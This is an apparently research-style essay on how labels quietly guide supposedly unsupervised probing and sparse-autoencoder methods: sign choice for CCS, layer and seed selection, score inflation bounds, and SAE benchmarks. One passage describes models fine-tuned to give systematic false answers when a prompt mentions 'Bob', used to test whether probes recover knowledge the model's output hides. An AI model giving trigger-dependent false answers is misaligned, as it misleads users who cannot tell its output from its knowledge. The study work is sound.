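Choosing whichever sign gives the higher accuracy barely inflates the score of an accurate probe. Random guessing would almost never get 95 percent of 400 questions right, even with the better sign chosen afterward. But the labels still determine whether the probe scores 95 or 5 percent, and a researcher would need another way to choose the sign for questions without known answers.

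### What a new sign for each dataset can hide

If a direction represents truth, a high score should mean "true" whether the statement is about a film or a city, so the sign should need to be chosen only once. Choosing it separately for each dataset removes this requirement.

| Test set | Accuracy with one sign throughout | Accuracy with the better sign for each set |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | 95% |
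| Statements about cities | 90% | 90% |
| Negated statements about cities | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 92% |

Someone who set the probe's sign on film reviews and then used the probe on negated statements would get nine out of ten wrong, even though transfer looks excellent in the right-hand column.

Burns and colleagues tested transfer by fitting CCS on each dataset and testing it on every other one. They took the result as evidence that models may have a task-independent representation of truth. Their paper gives only a general rule for choosing the sign, which is to take the higher accuracy on "a given test set". Read literally, this rule could give every transfer result its own sign. Probes fitted on the Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across ten datasets. If one dataset with a reported accuracy of 90 percent had needed the opposite sign from the rest, using one sign for all ten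 would lower its accuracy to 10 percent and the average to 63.8 percent.

The paper contains no sign of such a reversal, but the published accuracies don't rule it out. This would be easy to check because the labels already exist. The researchers could choose the sign on the dataset used for fitting and keep it for all the others. A reversal would then appear as an accuracy far below 50 percent.

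Burns and colleagues fitted one probe on all datasets together and got an average accuracy of 71.5 percent, and Roger also found that a single probe loses little accuracy compared with a separate probe for each dataset. This doesn't solve the problem, because a probe that reverses its answers on one whole dataset can have the same CCS loss as one that doesn't. If the evaluation again picks the better sign for each dataset, nobody will notice the reversal.

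### Reversal under negation

Negation is a natural place to look for reversals. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) showed in *Truth is Universal* that language models encode truth and negation in a small shared set of directions. Schouten and Bloem replicated this result in the experiment where they varied the country and the word "not". The top two directions from that experiment score four versions of a statement as follows.

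| Statement | Truth | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | high | high |
| Paris is in Spain | false | low | low |
| Paris is not in France | false | low | high |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | high | low |

The second direction separates true from false among both affirmative and negated statements, but with opposite signs. It would look like an excellent truth direction if its sign were chosen separately for each group, but with a single sign it would be right half of the time on an equal mixture of the two.

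A method given only affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions, because they agree on every example, so it will probably find a mixture. Suppose true affirmative statements lie at (*a*, *b*), where the coordinates are their scores on the first and second directions, and false ones lie at (−*a*, −*b*). PCA then picks the line through these two points. True negated statements lie at (*a*, −*b*), and projecting them onto (*a*, *b*) gives *a*² − *b*². If *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, true affirmative statements score 5 and true negated ones score 3, so the direction still works for negated statements, though less well. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the scores are 5 and −3, so the direction is reversed for negated statements.

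In Schouten and Bloem's data, truth ranked above the direction that ignores negation, and their pairs varied the two properties equally often. This suggests that, at the layer they studied, a direction fitted on affirmative statements would weaken on negated ones but not reverse. The replication is evidence that a reversing direction exists and is prominent, but not that CCS or PCA would find it. The ranking could differ in another layer or model.

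Other work gives reasons to expect this kind of problem. Schouten and Bloem used city statements from Marks and Tegmark (2024), who they say noted that correlations between truth and other properties can keep a classifier from finding the truth direction. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found several settings in which CCS failed to learn the truth of sentences, possibly because it learned something else.

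The choice of contrast pairs can make CCS less likely to find the second direction. If each pair consists of a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", the second direction gives both statements the same score. CCS penalizes this because it violates consistency. Pairs that change only the country don't have this effect.

### Using "and" and "or" to set the sign

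In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe a way to set the sign without labels. Take two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain". If the probe separates truth correctly, exactly one of them is true, and nobody needs to know which. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one, so the false side is wherever the probe puts the "and" statement. They say this is possible in principle but report no experiment. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, have since used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised.

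The test assumes that the model evaluates compound statements and that the direction treats them like simple ones. The probe doesn't need to be very accurate. Suppose half of the simple statements are true and the probe is right 75 percent of the time on both simple and compound statements, with independent errors. Two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides have opposite truth values in only 62.5 percent of cases, but joining them with "and" also gives a false statement when both are false. The compound is therefore false in 81 percent of cases, and the probe puts it on the false side in 66 percent. A majority vote over about a hundred compounds would correctly identify which end means true more than 99 percent of the time.

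The accuracies in *CCS on compound sentences* make this plausible for "and". Probes fitted on simple answers reached 75 percent accuracy on "and" statements with both Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, but only 64 and 61 percent on "or" statements. At 60 percent accuracy, a vote over a hundred "or" statements would be right about 90 percent of the time. The post attributes the weaker results to the ambiguity of "or", which can include or exclude the case where both parts are true. That ambiguity should matter less in the sign test, which looks for two statements where only one is true.

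However, the experiment didn't test the sign rule, and it used known answers to balance the compound statements. If it also used whichever sign scored better on each test set, as is usual with CCS, its accuracies would not show whether the direction reverses between simple and compound statements. The sign rule depends on the direction not reversing.

Systematic errors are a more serious problem than random ones. If the direction responds to length or to the word "and", all the compound statements may fall on one side, whichever end means true. The usual subtraction of averages makes this worse because almost all of the "and" statements are false, which leaves the batch badly unbalanced.

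A possible solution is to join statements from the same side as well. Joining two statements from side A with "and" gives a statement that belongs on side A whether A is the true side or the false side, and the same holds for side B. A batch with equal numbers of A pairs and B pairs, plus a few mixed pairs, would be close to balanced, and the mixed pairs should resemble whichever side is false.

The conjunction test uses only the rules of logic, so it needs no labels. It sets the direction's sign but does not show that the direction represents truth. A direction for "most people believe this" could also pass, since people who reject one part of an "and" statement usually reject the whole.

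### Using the model's answers, known statements or a frozen sign

Another rule that needs no labels is to choose the sign that agrees more often with the model's own direct answers. This works if those answers are usually right. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, UnifiedQA's answers averaged 80 percent accuracy, which would be enough. GPT-J's averaged 56 percent, and CCS averaged 62 percent on the same model. If the errors of GPT-J and CCS were independent, the two would agree on 51 percent of questions, and with 400 questions the rule would pick the right sign only about 70 percent of the time. The rule would also fail if the model's answers were systematically false, which is when reading its activations is most useful.

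A researcher could instead add a few indisputably true statements as anchors, such as "Seven is larger than three", and choose the sign that classifies most of them correctly. If the probe with the correct sign is right on 90 percent of such statements, five anchors will identify that sign 99 percent of the time. If it is right on 75 percent, eleven anchors will do so 97 percent of the time. This method uses labels, but very few, and it can be used even when nobody can answer the questions of interest.

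Using easy statements as anchors assumes that the direction has the same orientation for them as for the difficult ones. Given the results on negation, the anchors should include negated statements and any other forms that occur in the target questions. They should also share the format and batch of those questions, because subtracting averages makes each score depend on the rest of the batch.

In a similar test, Canavan and colleagues fitted probes by adding the CCS loss on unlabelled examples to a supervised loss on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The labelled statements set the sign during the fit but also influence the direction, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of anchors alone. Combining the two losses only sometimes helped with the difficult datasets.

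Freezing the sign means choosing it with the labels of one dataset and keeping it for all others. This takes more labels than using a few anchors, but none from the new datasets. It assumes that the same end of the direction means true in every dataset, and unlike the better-of-two rule, it exposes the cases where this assumption fails. With a frozen sign, random directions again average about 50 percent accuracy on a new dataset, unless that dataset resembles the labelled one closely enough for the chosen sign to carry over.

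Canavan and colleagues came closest to testing a frozen sign. They fitted probes only on the labelled number comparisons, then applied them to sequences of computer commands without choosing a new sign. The AUROC was above 0.5 with both models, so the orientation carried over from numbers to malicious code. However, those probes were supervised, and a direction from CCS or PCA might be less stable.

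## Choosing the layer, the seed and other settings

A researcher needs a single direction before choosing its sign. CCS and PCA return a different direction at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. CCS also starts from a random direction, so its result can change from run to run. Ten CCS runs at every layer give the researcher 320 directions to choose from, and labels often guide the choice.

### How researchers choose a layer

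Some researchers fix the layer in advance. Burns and colleagues used the last layer of every model for their main results, and Schouten and Bloem used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b throughout. Burns and colleagues also ran CCS on every second layer and found that the middle layers of T5 and UnifiedQA did better than the last one. Keeping the last layer lowered their accuracy somewhat, but they needed no labels to choose it. A fixed layer can still depend on labels indirectly, if a researcher picks a middle layer because earlier papers found high accuracy there. This is fairly harmless, since researchers can also use those earlier findings when they study questions that nobody can answer.

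Another way to choose is to compare unsupervised losses. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 each consist of an encoder, which reads the text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Burns and colleagues ran CCS on the last layer of both parts and kept the part that generally had the lower loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

The most direct way to choose the layer, seed and other settings is by accuracy on labelled validation examples, as the first study of code correctness did. Testing on separate examples keeps this choice from inflating the reported accuracy, but the method works only when labels are available.

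A compromise is to use labels from an easier task. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. (This Alice is unrelated to the film expert.) For example, when the prompt mentions Bob, a model accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 23 = 45. In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt.

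They chose the earliest layer *l* that satisfies

AUROC(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5),

where the AUROC comes from labelled validation examples of the kind used for fitting. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88. A probe that first passes 0.88 at layer 14 and peaks at layer 25 would therefore come from layer 14. If no layer beats chance, the rule falls back on the middle one. In the hardest test, the validation examples were Alice's easy questions, so applying the rule took no labels for the questions of interest.

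Designing the rule did take such labels. With Alice in the prompt, the model gives the correct answer, so accuracy on Alice's questions can't distinguish a direction for the correct answer from a direction for what the model is about to output. Mallen and colleagues preferred early layers partly because, on Bob's questions, logistic regression still gave correct answers in the middle layers but sometimes followed the model's false output in later ones. Seeing this required the correct answers to Bob's questions. The rule is probably sound anyway, since earlier work also favours middle layers and a single rule for 96 models leaves little room for tuning, but its success on these models is not independent of the observations that suggested it.

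### Why the same help strengthens a failure and weakens a success

Canavan and colleagues needed labels to find the layer where CCS performed best on unmodified mathematics problems. A researcher working on questions no one can answer would have no labels to use for this.

Using labels to choose the layer strengthens the negative findings. Adding a professor's opinion to the same problems reduced accuracy even at a layer where CCS was known to work, so a careless choice of layer can't explain the failure. A user without labels should expect to do no better on average.

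They found that CCS did about as well when every solution in the training set was incorrect as when half were correct. But someone who had only incorrect solutions could not have compared layers by accuracy, because that comparison requires both correct and incorrect solutions. The result shows that CCS can work with such a training set once someone has found a good layer, but not how often it would work at a layer chosen without labels.

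The argument about negative findings also has limits, because the layer that suited CCS on mathematics may not be the best one for recognising malicious commands. The poor results on commands show that a layer chosen on one task did not work well on another, which is relevant to anyone who plans to choose layers that way, but they don't show that every layer would have failed. To show that, a researcher would have to use labels from the commands, try every layer and report that even the best one did badly. Comparisons between methods also need care, because the best layer for CCS may not be the best for PCA.

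### What a probe reads at different layers

The choice of layer can change both what a direction represents and how well it scores. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger added short suffixes after the answer in each prompt and ran CCS on the 28-layer GPT-J at the last layer and eight layers earlier. With no suffix or just a full stop, the two layers gave about the same accuracy. But when the suffix was "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:", accuracy sometimes fell sharply at the last layer and fell less at the earlier one. In UnifiedQA's encoder, the suffixes had no effect at either depth.

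Roger speculates that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers and discards what it doesn't need for predicting the next token. When a prompt ends in "Yes", whether that answer is true may well affect what comes next. After "Mark for this question:", the next token also depends on other things.

Supervised logistic regression still worked at the last layer with every suffix, so the information was still there. Roger could not explain this result, but the suffix probably made truth less salient without removing it. Logistic regression can use a direction along which the activations vary only a little, whereas the confidence term draws CCS towards directions of high variance. If this is right, truth was decodable at both layers but salient only at the earlier one, and testing only the last layer would lead to the wrong conclusion about GPT-J.

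Burns and colleagues' test with wrongly answered questions revealed a similar contrast between UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Wrong answers in front |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA's direct answers | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0% | 73.5% |

On ordinary prompts, CCS accuracy differs by about one point between the encoder and the decoder, so the choice seems unimportant. With the misleading text, CCS on the decoder loses almost as much accuracy as the model's own answers. The claim that CCS withstands misleading prompts therefore depends on using the encoder. Burns and colleagues chose the encoder for its lower loss, without using labels, so this isn't hidden supervision. But the difference in loss didn't show which part depends more on the model's output.

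The risk varies by method. Mallen and colleagues found that CCS and PCA rarely followed Bob's false answers at any layer, and that their accuracy on Alice's easy questions predicted their accuracy on Bob's hard ones well. Supervised probes were much less predictable. Labels from an easy task may therefore be enough to find a good layer for CCS. But the supervised probes were more accurate at the layers the rule selected. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75 percent of the gap in AUROC between a probe that reproduces Bob's answers and one that gives correct answers, while CCS recovered 54 percent.

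### How much a choice can inflate a score

Suppose that the probes at all 32 layers guess, and that a researcher tests them on 200 questions and reports the best. For one guessing probe, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 0.5/√200, or 3.5 points. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer is therefore expected to score

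50 + 2.07 × 3.5 ≈ 57 percent.

If the researcher also takes the better sign at each layer, the figure rises to about 58 percent.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit that applies to any way of choosing, including a person looking through plots. Let σ describe how much each score varies from one sample of data to the next. On average, the reported score differs from its true value by at most

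σ√(2*I*),

where *I* is the mutual information between the choice and the errors in the scores. It measures how much someone could learn about those errors from knowing which option the researcher picked. For accuracy on *n* questions, σ is at most 0.5/√*n*.

A choice among *K* options carries at most log₂ *K* bits of information, so choosing one of 32 layers carries at most 5 bits. The formula uses natural units, in which one bit is 0.69, and gives a limit of 3.5 × √(2 × 5 × 0.69) ≈ 9.3 points. The table compares this limit with the expected result for guessing probes whose errors are independent.

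| Options | Bits, at most | Expected best score, 200 questions | Limit, 200 questions | Expected best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 2 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| 32 layers | 5 | 57% | 59% | 53% |
| 32 layers, 10 prompts each | 8.3 | 60% | 62% | 55% |

Trying ten times as many settings adds only about three points to the inflation, while using five times as many test questions cuts it by more than half. A large test set therefore limits the inflation better than a short list of settings does.

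Choosing the best of 32 real layers inflates the score less than the table suggests, because the layers are not independent. Each layer adds its results to the list it received, so probes at neighbouring layers tend to get the same questions right by luck. Suppose all 32 layers share 90 percent of the chance variance in their scores. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it does not affect which layer scores best. That depends on the remaining 10 percent, which has a standard deviation of √0.1 × 3.5 = 1.1 points. The best layer is then expected to score 50 + 2.07 × 1.1, or about 52 percent.

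Inflation is also smaller when one option is clearly best, because that option wins in nearly every sample and luck has little effect on the choice. Russo and Zou simulated a choice among 1,000 options of which only one had a real effect, and the bias shrank as that effect grew. If one of the 32 layers would win in 90 percent of samples and the other 31 shared the rest equally, the choice would carry just under one bit of information instead of five, and the limit would fall from 9.3 to 4.1 points.

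Choosing settings on one set of questions and testing on an independent set removes the bias. So does choosing by a quantity unrelated to the errors. Russo and Zou give the example of scientists who keep the biological marker with the largest variance and then report its mean. If the measurements are normally distributed, the sample variance is independent of the sample mean, so the choice adds no bias. Choosing by the CCS loss also adds no bias when a probe is only guessing, because the loss depends on the activations alone and contains no information about which guesses happen to match the labels.

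None of this limits how much labels can influence which feature a researcher reports. On COPA, the eigenvalue method's sentiment direction has 53 percent accuracy and its second direction has 70 percent. Choosing between them takes one bit of information from the labels. With 200 test questions, one bit can inflate the score by at most 4.2 points on average, so most of the 17-point difference must be real, and fresh labels would confirm it. But that bit determines whether the researcher reports that the method found sentiment or plausibility. Similarly, one bit can determine whether the researcher chooses a middle layer, where a probe gives the correct answer, or a late layer, where it repeats the model's output.

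### Seeds, restarts and the examples used for fitting

A random seed sets the starting point of a CCS run. In Schouten and Bloem's 30 runs per dataset, the seed sometimes made no difference and sometimes determined whether the method worked at all.

| Dataset and token | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
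| SNLI, answer | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48% | 93% | 94% | 89% |
| COPA, answer | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| RTE, full stop | 45% | 57% | 68% | 58% |

Someone who uses labels to pick the best run would report 68 percent on COPA, where a typical run gets 55 percent. Luck alone would not produce such a gap, because with the 200 test questions used in the original CCS paper, the best of 30 probes guessing independently would average 57 percent. The best run had probably found a direction related to plausibility that most runs missed, and using the labels to choose that run selected the direction.

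The usual practice, followed by both Burns and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues, is to run CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest unsupervised loss. Burns and colleagues also chose their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during fitting, because it consistently led to a low loss. These choices use no labels, so a user with unanswerable questions could make them the same way.

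Restarts help only if the runs with the lowest loss are also more accurate than the rest. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues give no reason to expect this in general, and a run that perfectly predicts a random word in the prompt can also have a very low loss. Plotting each run's loss against its accuracy on answerable questions is an easy way to check.

Papers also differ in which accuracy they report. The average over all seeds is what a user would expect from a single random run, and the accuracy of the lowest-loss run is what a user would get by following the usual practice. Finding the run with the highest accuracy requires labels. The eigenvalue method has no random start, so there are no seeds to choose between, but on SNLI and EntailmentBank it scored four points below the median CCS run.

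Agreement between seeds is only limited evidence that CCS has found the intended property. On datasets where CCS was accurate, Roger found that different seeds led to roughly the same direction. Roger counts a cosine similarity of 0.4 as large in this setting, which is reasonable because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. But if an unintended property were very prominent, runs from every seed would also agree on that property.

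The choice of examples for fitting can matter more than any of these settings. Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS in two ways and tested both on Bob's hard questions. Fitted on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54 percent of the gap between false and correct answers. Fitted on all the examples, including Bob's, it recovered 15 percent. For PCA the figures were 54 and 36 percent. An unsupervised method is supposed to be able to learn from questions that nobody can label, yet here it did better without them. To restrict the fit to trustworthy examples, someone has to know which examples those are. That knowledge counts as supervision, even if the fitting step never receives an answer. (The two fits also differed in how they got their sign, since the second used Alice's correct answers on the full range of questions.)

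### Can anyone recognise a good run without labels?

Researchers who work with images met this problem earlier and studied it on a much larger scale. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each number in a model's summary of an image corresponds to one factor, such as an object's size or colour. They used variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct the image from them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation.

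A simple case shows why. Let size *s* and colour *c* be independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and define

*u* = (*s* + *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *c*)/√2.

Then *u* and *v* are also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A program that draws images from *s* and *c* can be rewritten to start from *u* and *v*, compute the size and colour, and draw exactly the same images, so the images cannot be used to tell which program produced them. But a representation consisting of *u* and *v* mixes size and colour completely, since changing the size alone changes both numbers. The theorem extends this to any independent factors whose joint distribution has a density, and shows that there are always infinitely many such mixtures.

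The task is still possible under the theorem, but a method needs correct assumptions about both the model and the data. The theorem also allows the factors to be mixed in any nonlinear way. An older result from signal processing shows that independent factors can be recovered from linear mixtures if the factors are not normally distributed, so the theorem doesn't rule out finding linear directions in a language model. The experiments of Locatello and colleagues are more relevant here because they tested whether anyone could pick out the good models.

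"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" compares 12,600 models, trained with six methods at six settings each, from 50 seeds and on seven datasets. The true factors in these datasets are known, so every model could be scored on six measures of disentanglement. The method accounted for 37 percent of the variance in the scores, and the method and setting together for 59 percent. The remaining 41 percent came from the seed. A model trained with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

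Locatello and colleagues then looked for ways to find the good runs without labels. No setting was consistently best. Label-free quantities such as the reconstruction error were sometimes correlated with the scores, but without a clear pattern. They also used labels from one dataset to choose a method and setting, then applied that choice elsewhere. The table shows how often the resulting model did at least as well as one picked at random, where chance is about 50 percent.

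| Where the chosen setting was used | Same measure of disentanglement | Different measure |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new seed | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

So labels from another dataset helped only slightly, and researchers could not use them to tell good seeds from bad ones on the new dataset. The column for a different measure shows a separate problem. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, an extended account from 2020, adds that the measures capture systematically different notions of disentanglement. Even a researcher with all the labels has to decide which notion to optimise.

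These results don't transfer directly to probes, because a variational autoencoder learns a whole network, while CCS learns one direction in an existing network and PCA has no seed. But one of their arguments does. Locatello and colleagues point out that if some combination of setting and seed scores well, this proves that a good model exists but gives no guidance on how to find it. A high score at the best of 32 layers and 30 seeds likewise shows that a property is decodable without showing that the method finds it.

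Besides the loss, there are a few label-free criteria for choosing directions in language models, such as Schouten and Bloem's check for a single outstanding eigenvalue. Mallen and colleagues suggest searching for properties that truth should have, such as staying the same when someone rewords a statement. That would rule out directions that respond to punctuation or a particular phrase. But political leaning also stays the same after rewording, and it can produce a strong contrast that every seed finds. A direction for political leaning could therefore pass all these checks on the PolitiFact statements, and only labels for factual correctness would show that it was the wrong direction.

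## Training a sparse dictionary and picking features from it

At each layer, CCS gives one direction and PCA gives a ranked list of them. A sparse autoencoder gives thousands of directions in no particular order. Training one requires no labels, but researchers often use labels to decide how to set it up, and nearly always use them to search it for a particular concept.

### What the training rewards

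Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form of the objective. For an activation *x*, the SAE computes one number for each dictionary entry,

*h* = ReLU(*Ex* + *a*),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the entries' directions, which are the columns of *D*:

*x̂* = *Dh* + *b*.

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *a* and *b* to minimise the average of

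‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the numbers in *h* times a constant λ, so it is large when many entries are active. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking *h* and lengthening the directions. The formula contains only activations and the network's own weights, with no term for sentiment, truth or any other concept.

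Newer architectures control sparsity in other ways, none of which uses labels. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest numbers in *h*, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit on average over a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each entry. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, so a small group of entries has to reconstruct the activation on its own before the larger groups add detail.

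Sparsity still influences which concepts get an entry, and the result can differ from what a person would expect. Suppose that a model represents "mammal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for "pig". The activation at "cow" is then (1, 0) and the activation at "pig" is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct both perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active at "cow" | Active at "pig" | Sum at "pig" |
|---|---|---|---|
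| "Mammal" (1, 0) and "pig" (0, 1) | mammal: 1 | mammal: 1, pig: 1 | 2 |
| "Mammal except pig" (1, 0) and "pig" (0.71, 0.71) | mammal except pig: 1 | pig: 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favors the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption. In their example, a feature for words that start with S might fire on 95 percent of those words and miss an arbitrary 5 percent that other features have absorbed.

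For a similar reason, whoever chooses the training text limits which distinctions the dictionary can contain. If pigs were the only mammals in the text, "mammal" and "pig" would always occur together and a single entry at (0.71, 0.71) would cover both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always co-occur. The influence of this choice is weak with a broad sample of web text, but it grows when a researcher assembles the text with a concept in mind.

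### Settings that reconstruction cannot decide

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, using activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 entries, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time. Reconstruction error alone is a poor way to choose these settings because, as they point out, an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything.

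Better reconstruction can make features less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often a feature active on a text stayed active when the text was paraphrased. For rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations), this rate fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent as *k* rose from 32 to 128. Dictionary size changed the rate by less than two points. Over the same range of *k*, the largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89.

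Preferring features that are more stable under paraphrase assumes that a feature should follow meaning rather than wording. This is often sensible, but it is an expectation about what the features should be. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare features may encode wording, and a paraphrase should switch those features off.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which two language models perform differently. It states that the features should be coherent, fine-grained and informative about performance differences, and it used these criteria to guide its settings. The SAE's input also combined each word's embedding with the language models' probabilities, so the dictionary had information about performance from the start. This is reasonable for a tool with a stated purpose, but the prominence of performance differences in such a dictionary shouldn't count as a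 discovery.

### Ranking dictionaries by familiar concepts

Reconstruction alone doesn't show which SAE is better, so researchers compare SAEs on benchmarks. Six of the eight measures in SAEBench start from something people had already chosen to look for.

| Measure | What people supply |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered (how well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations) | nothing about concepts |
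| Automated interpretability | no concept labels; a language model describes features and tests the descriptions |
| Sparse probing | 35 labelled tasks, including professions, languages and news topics |
| Feature absorption | the first letters of words |
| Spurious correlation removal | pairs of attributes such as profession and gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | classes such as professions |
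| RAVEL | facts about cities and Nobel laureates |
| Unlearning | a collection of texts and questions on dangerous biology |

Sparse probing uses labels to select features from the dictionary. For a concept such as "nurse", the benchmark averages each feature's activation over positive and negative examples, keeps the feature with the largest difference, and trains a small classifier on it. A dictionary scores well if one of its entries matches a listed concept, but it gets no credit for entries that represent something real that isn't on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such measures cover only a fraction of each dictionary because they require concepts with reliable labels.

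The ranking of SAEs depends on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but they did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two measures based on removing features, especially with 40 to 200 active entries. These five measures all depend on human concepts, so a researcher who picks a Matryoshka SAE for these results has used labels, even if the SAE was trained without them.

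This influence is limited because choosing one of 200 dictionaries conveys less than eight bits, far too little to determine which concepts 65,000 entries represent. If someone uses SAEBench to choose an architecture and then finds an unexpected feature for legal citations, the benchmark's labels for professions and languages contributed little to that finding. The labels matter much more for the claim that unsupervised training recovers concepts like professions, because the researcher kept the kind of dictionary that recovered those concepts best.

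Choosing between similar SAEs may not have this effect, since the rankings can be mostly noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. On several measures, including sparse probing with a single feature, a different variant scored best for each seed. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

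Chanin also built artificial activations from known features, so that the right dictionary was known. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The most reliable test of an unsupervised dictionary overall was also the one that used the most labels, a version of sparse probing with 113 labelled datasets instead of five.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers keep adding measures without first stating what a dictionary is for. They point out that a dictionary with fewer entries than there are concepts must merge or omit some concepts, while one with too many must contain duplicates or entries that never fire. The right size therefore depends on how finely someone wants to divide the concepts, which activations alone don't determine.

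### Choosing a dictionary size with bird attributes

Human annotations can guide the choice of dictionary size. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 entries on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

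For each attribute, they looked for the features that best matched the annotations. Their preferred method picks one feature, sets aside the images it accounts for, and repeats the search on the rest, up to three features in all. The attribute counts as present if any of these features is active. They scored each match with F1, which is high only if the features are active on most images with the attribute and few without it. They then subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from this one, because a larger dictionary matches more attributes by chance.

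A match can arise because two properties occur together, so Klotz and colleagues also tested the features on edited images. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object from a scene, and people checked doubtful edits. This produced 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scene images. The score rises when the matched features switch on as an attribute appears and off as it disappears.

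With CLIP, the results for birds were as follows.

| Architecture | Size with the best match to annotations | Response to edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 256 | follows the match |
| BatchTopK | 512 | follows the match |
| TopK | 2,048 | peaks at a small size, then falls sharply |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | roughly stable |

For the scenes, the match levelled off at 512 to 1,024 entries. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for every architecture except Matryoshka, which did best at 2,048 entries. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate sizes offer the best compromise. That conclusion is fair for CLIP, but with DINOv2 the declines were milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the edited birds at the largest sizes. The best size for a language model, whose dictionaries often have tens of thousands of entries, could be quite different.

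The annotations influenced the choice of dictionary size but did not fully determine it. On the bird dataset, which has 312 attributes, two architectures peaked at sizes near the number of labels, 256 and 512. The scene dataset has only 80 labels but needed more entries. The bird dataset may also have been too simple for large dictionaries, because the reconstruction error of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on test images rose with size.

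The annotations had a more direct influence on sparsity. For every architecture except JumpReLU, Klotz and colleagues allowed 32 active features per image because a bird image has 32 annotated attributes on average. A separate test supported this choice, with 16 and 32 giving the best compromise among the values they tried, but that test also used the annotations. So although these SAEs were trained without labels, their sparsity limit came from the annotations.

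A good feature can also score poorly because of how the images were annotated. When Klotz and colleagues looked up the features matched to "orange upperparts", three of the four images with the highest activations lacked that label and showed birds that were orange underneath. The features seem to have represented the colour orange, but the annotators had divided colour by body part, so the score fell. The lower score is correct under Klotz and colleagues' definition of interpretability as agreement with human concepts, but it is not evidence that the dictionary missed something in the model.

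### Searching thousands of features for one concept

Labels have a much stronger effect when a researcher is looking for a particular concept. The researcher usually runs labelled examples through the model, scores every feature by how well its activation separates positive from negative examples, and reports the best one. This selection is supervised even though the SAE was trained without labels, so saying only that an unsupervised SAE contains a feature for the concept omits how the feature was found.

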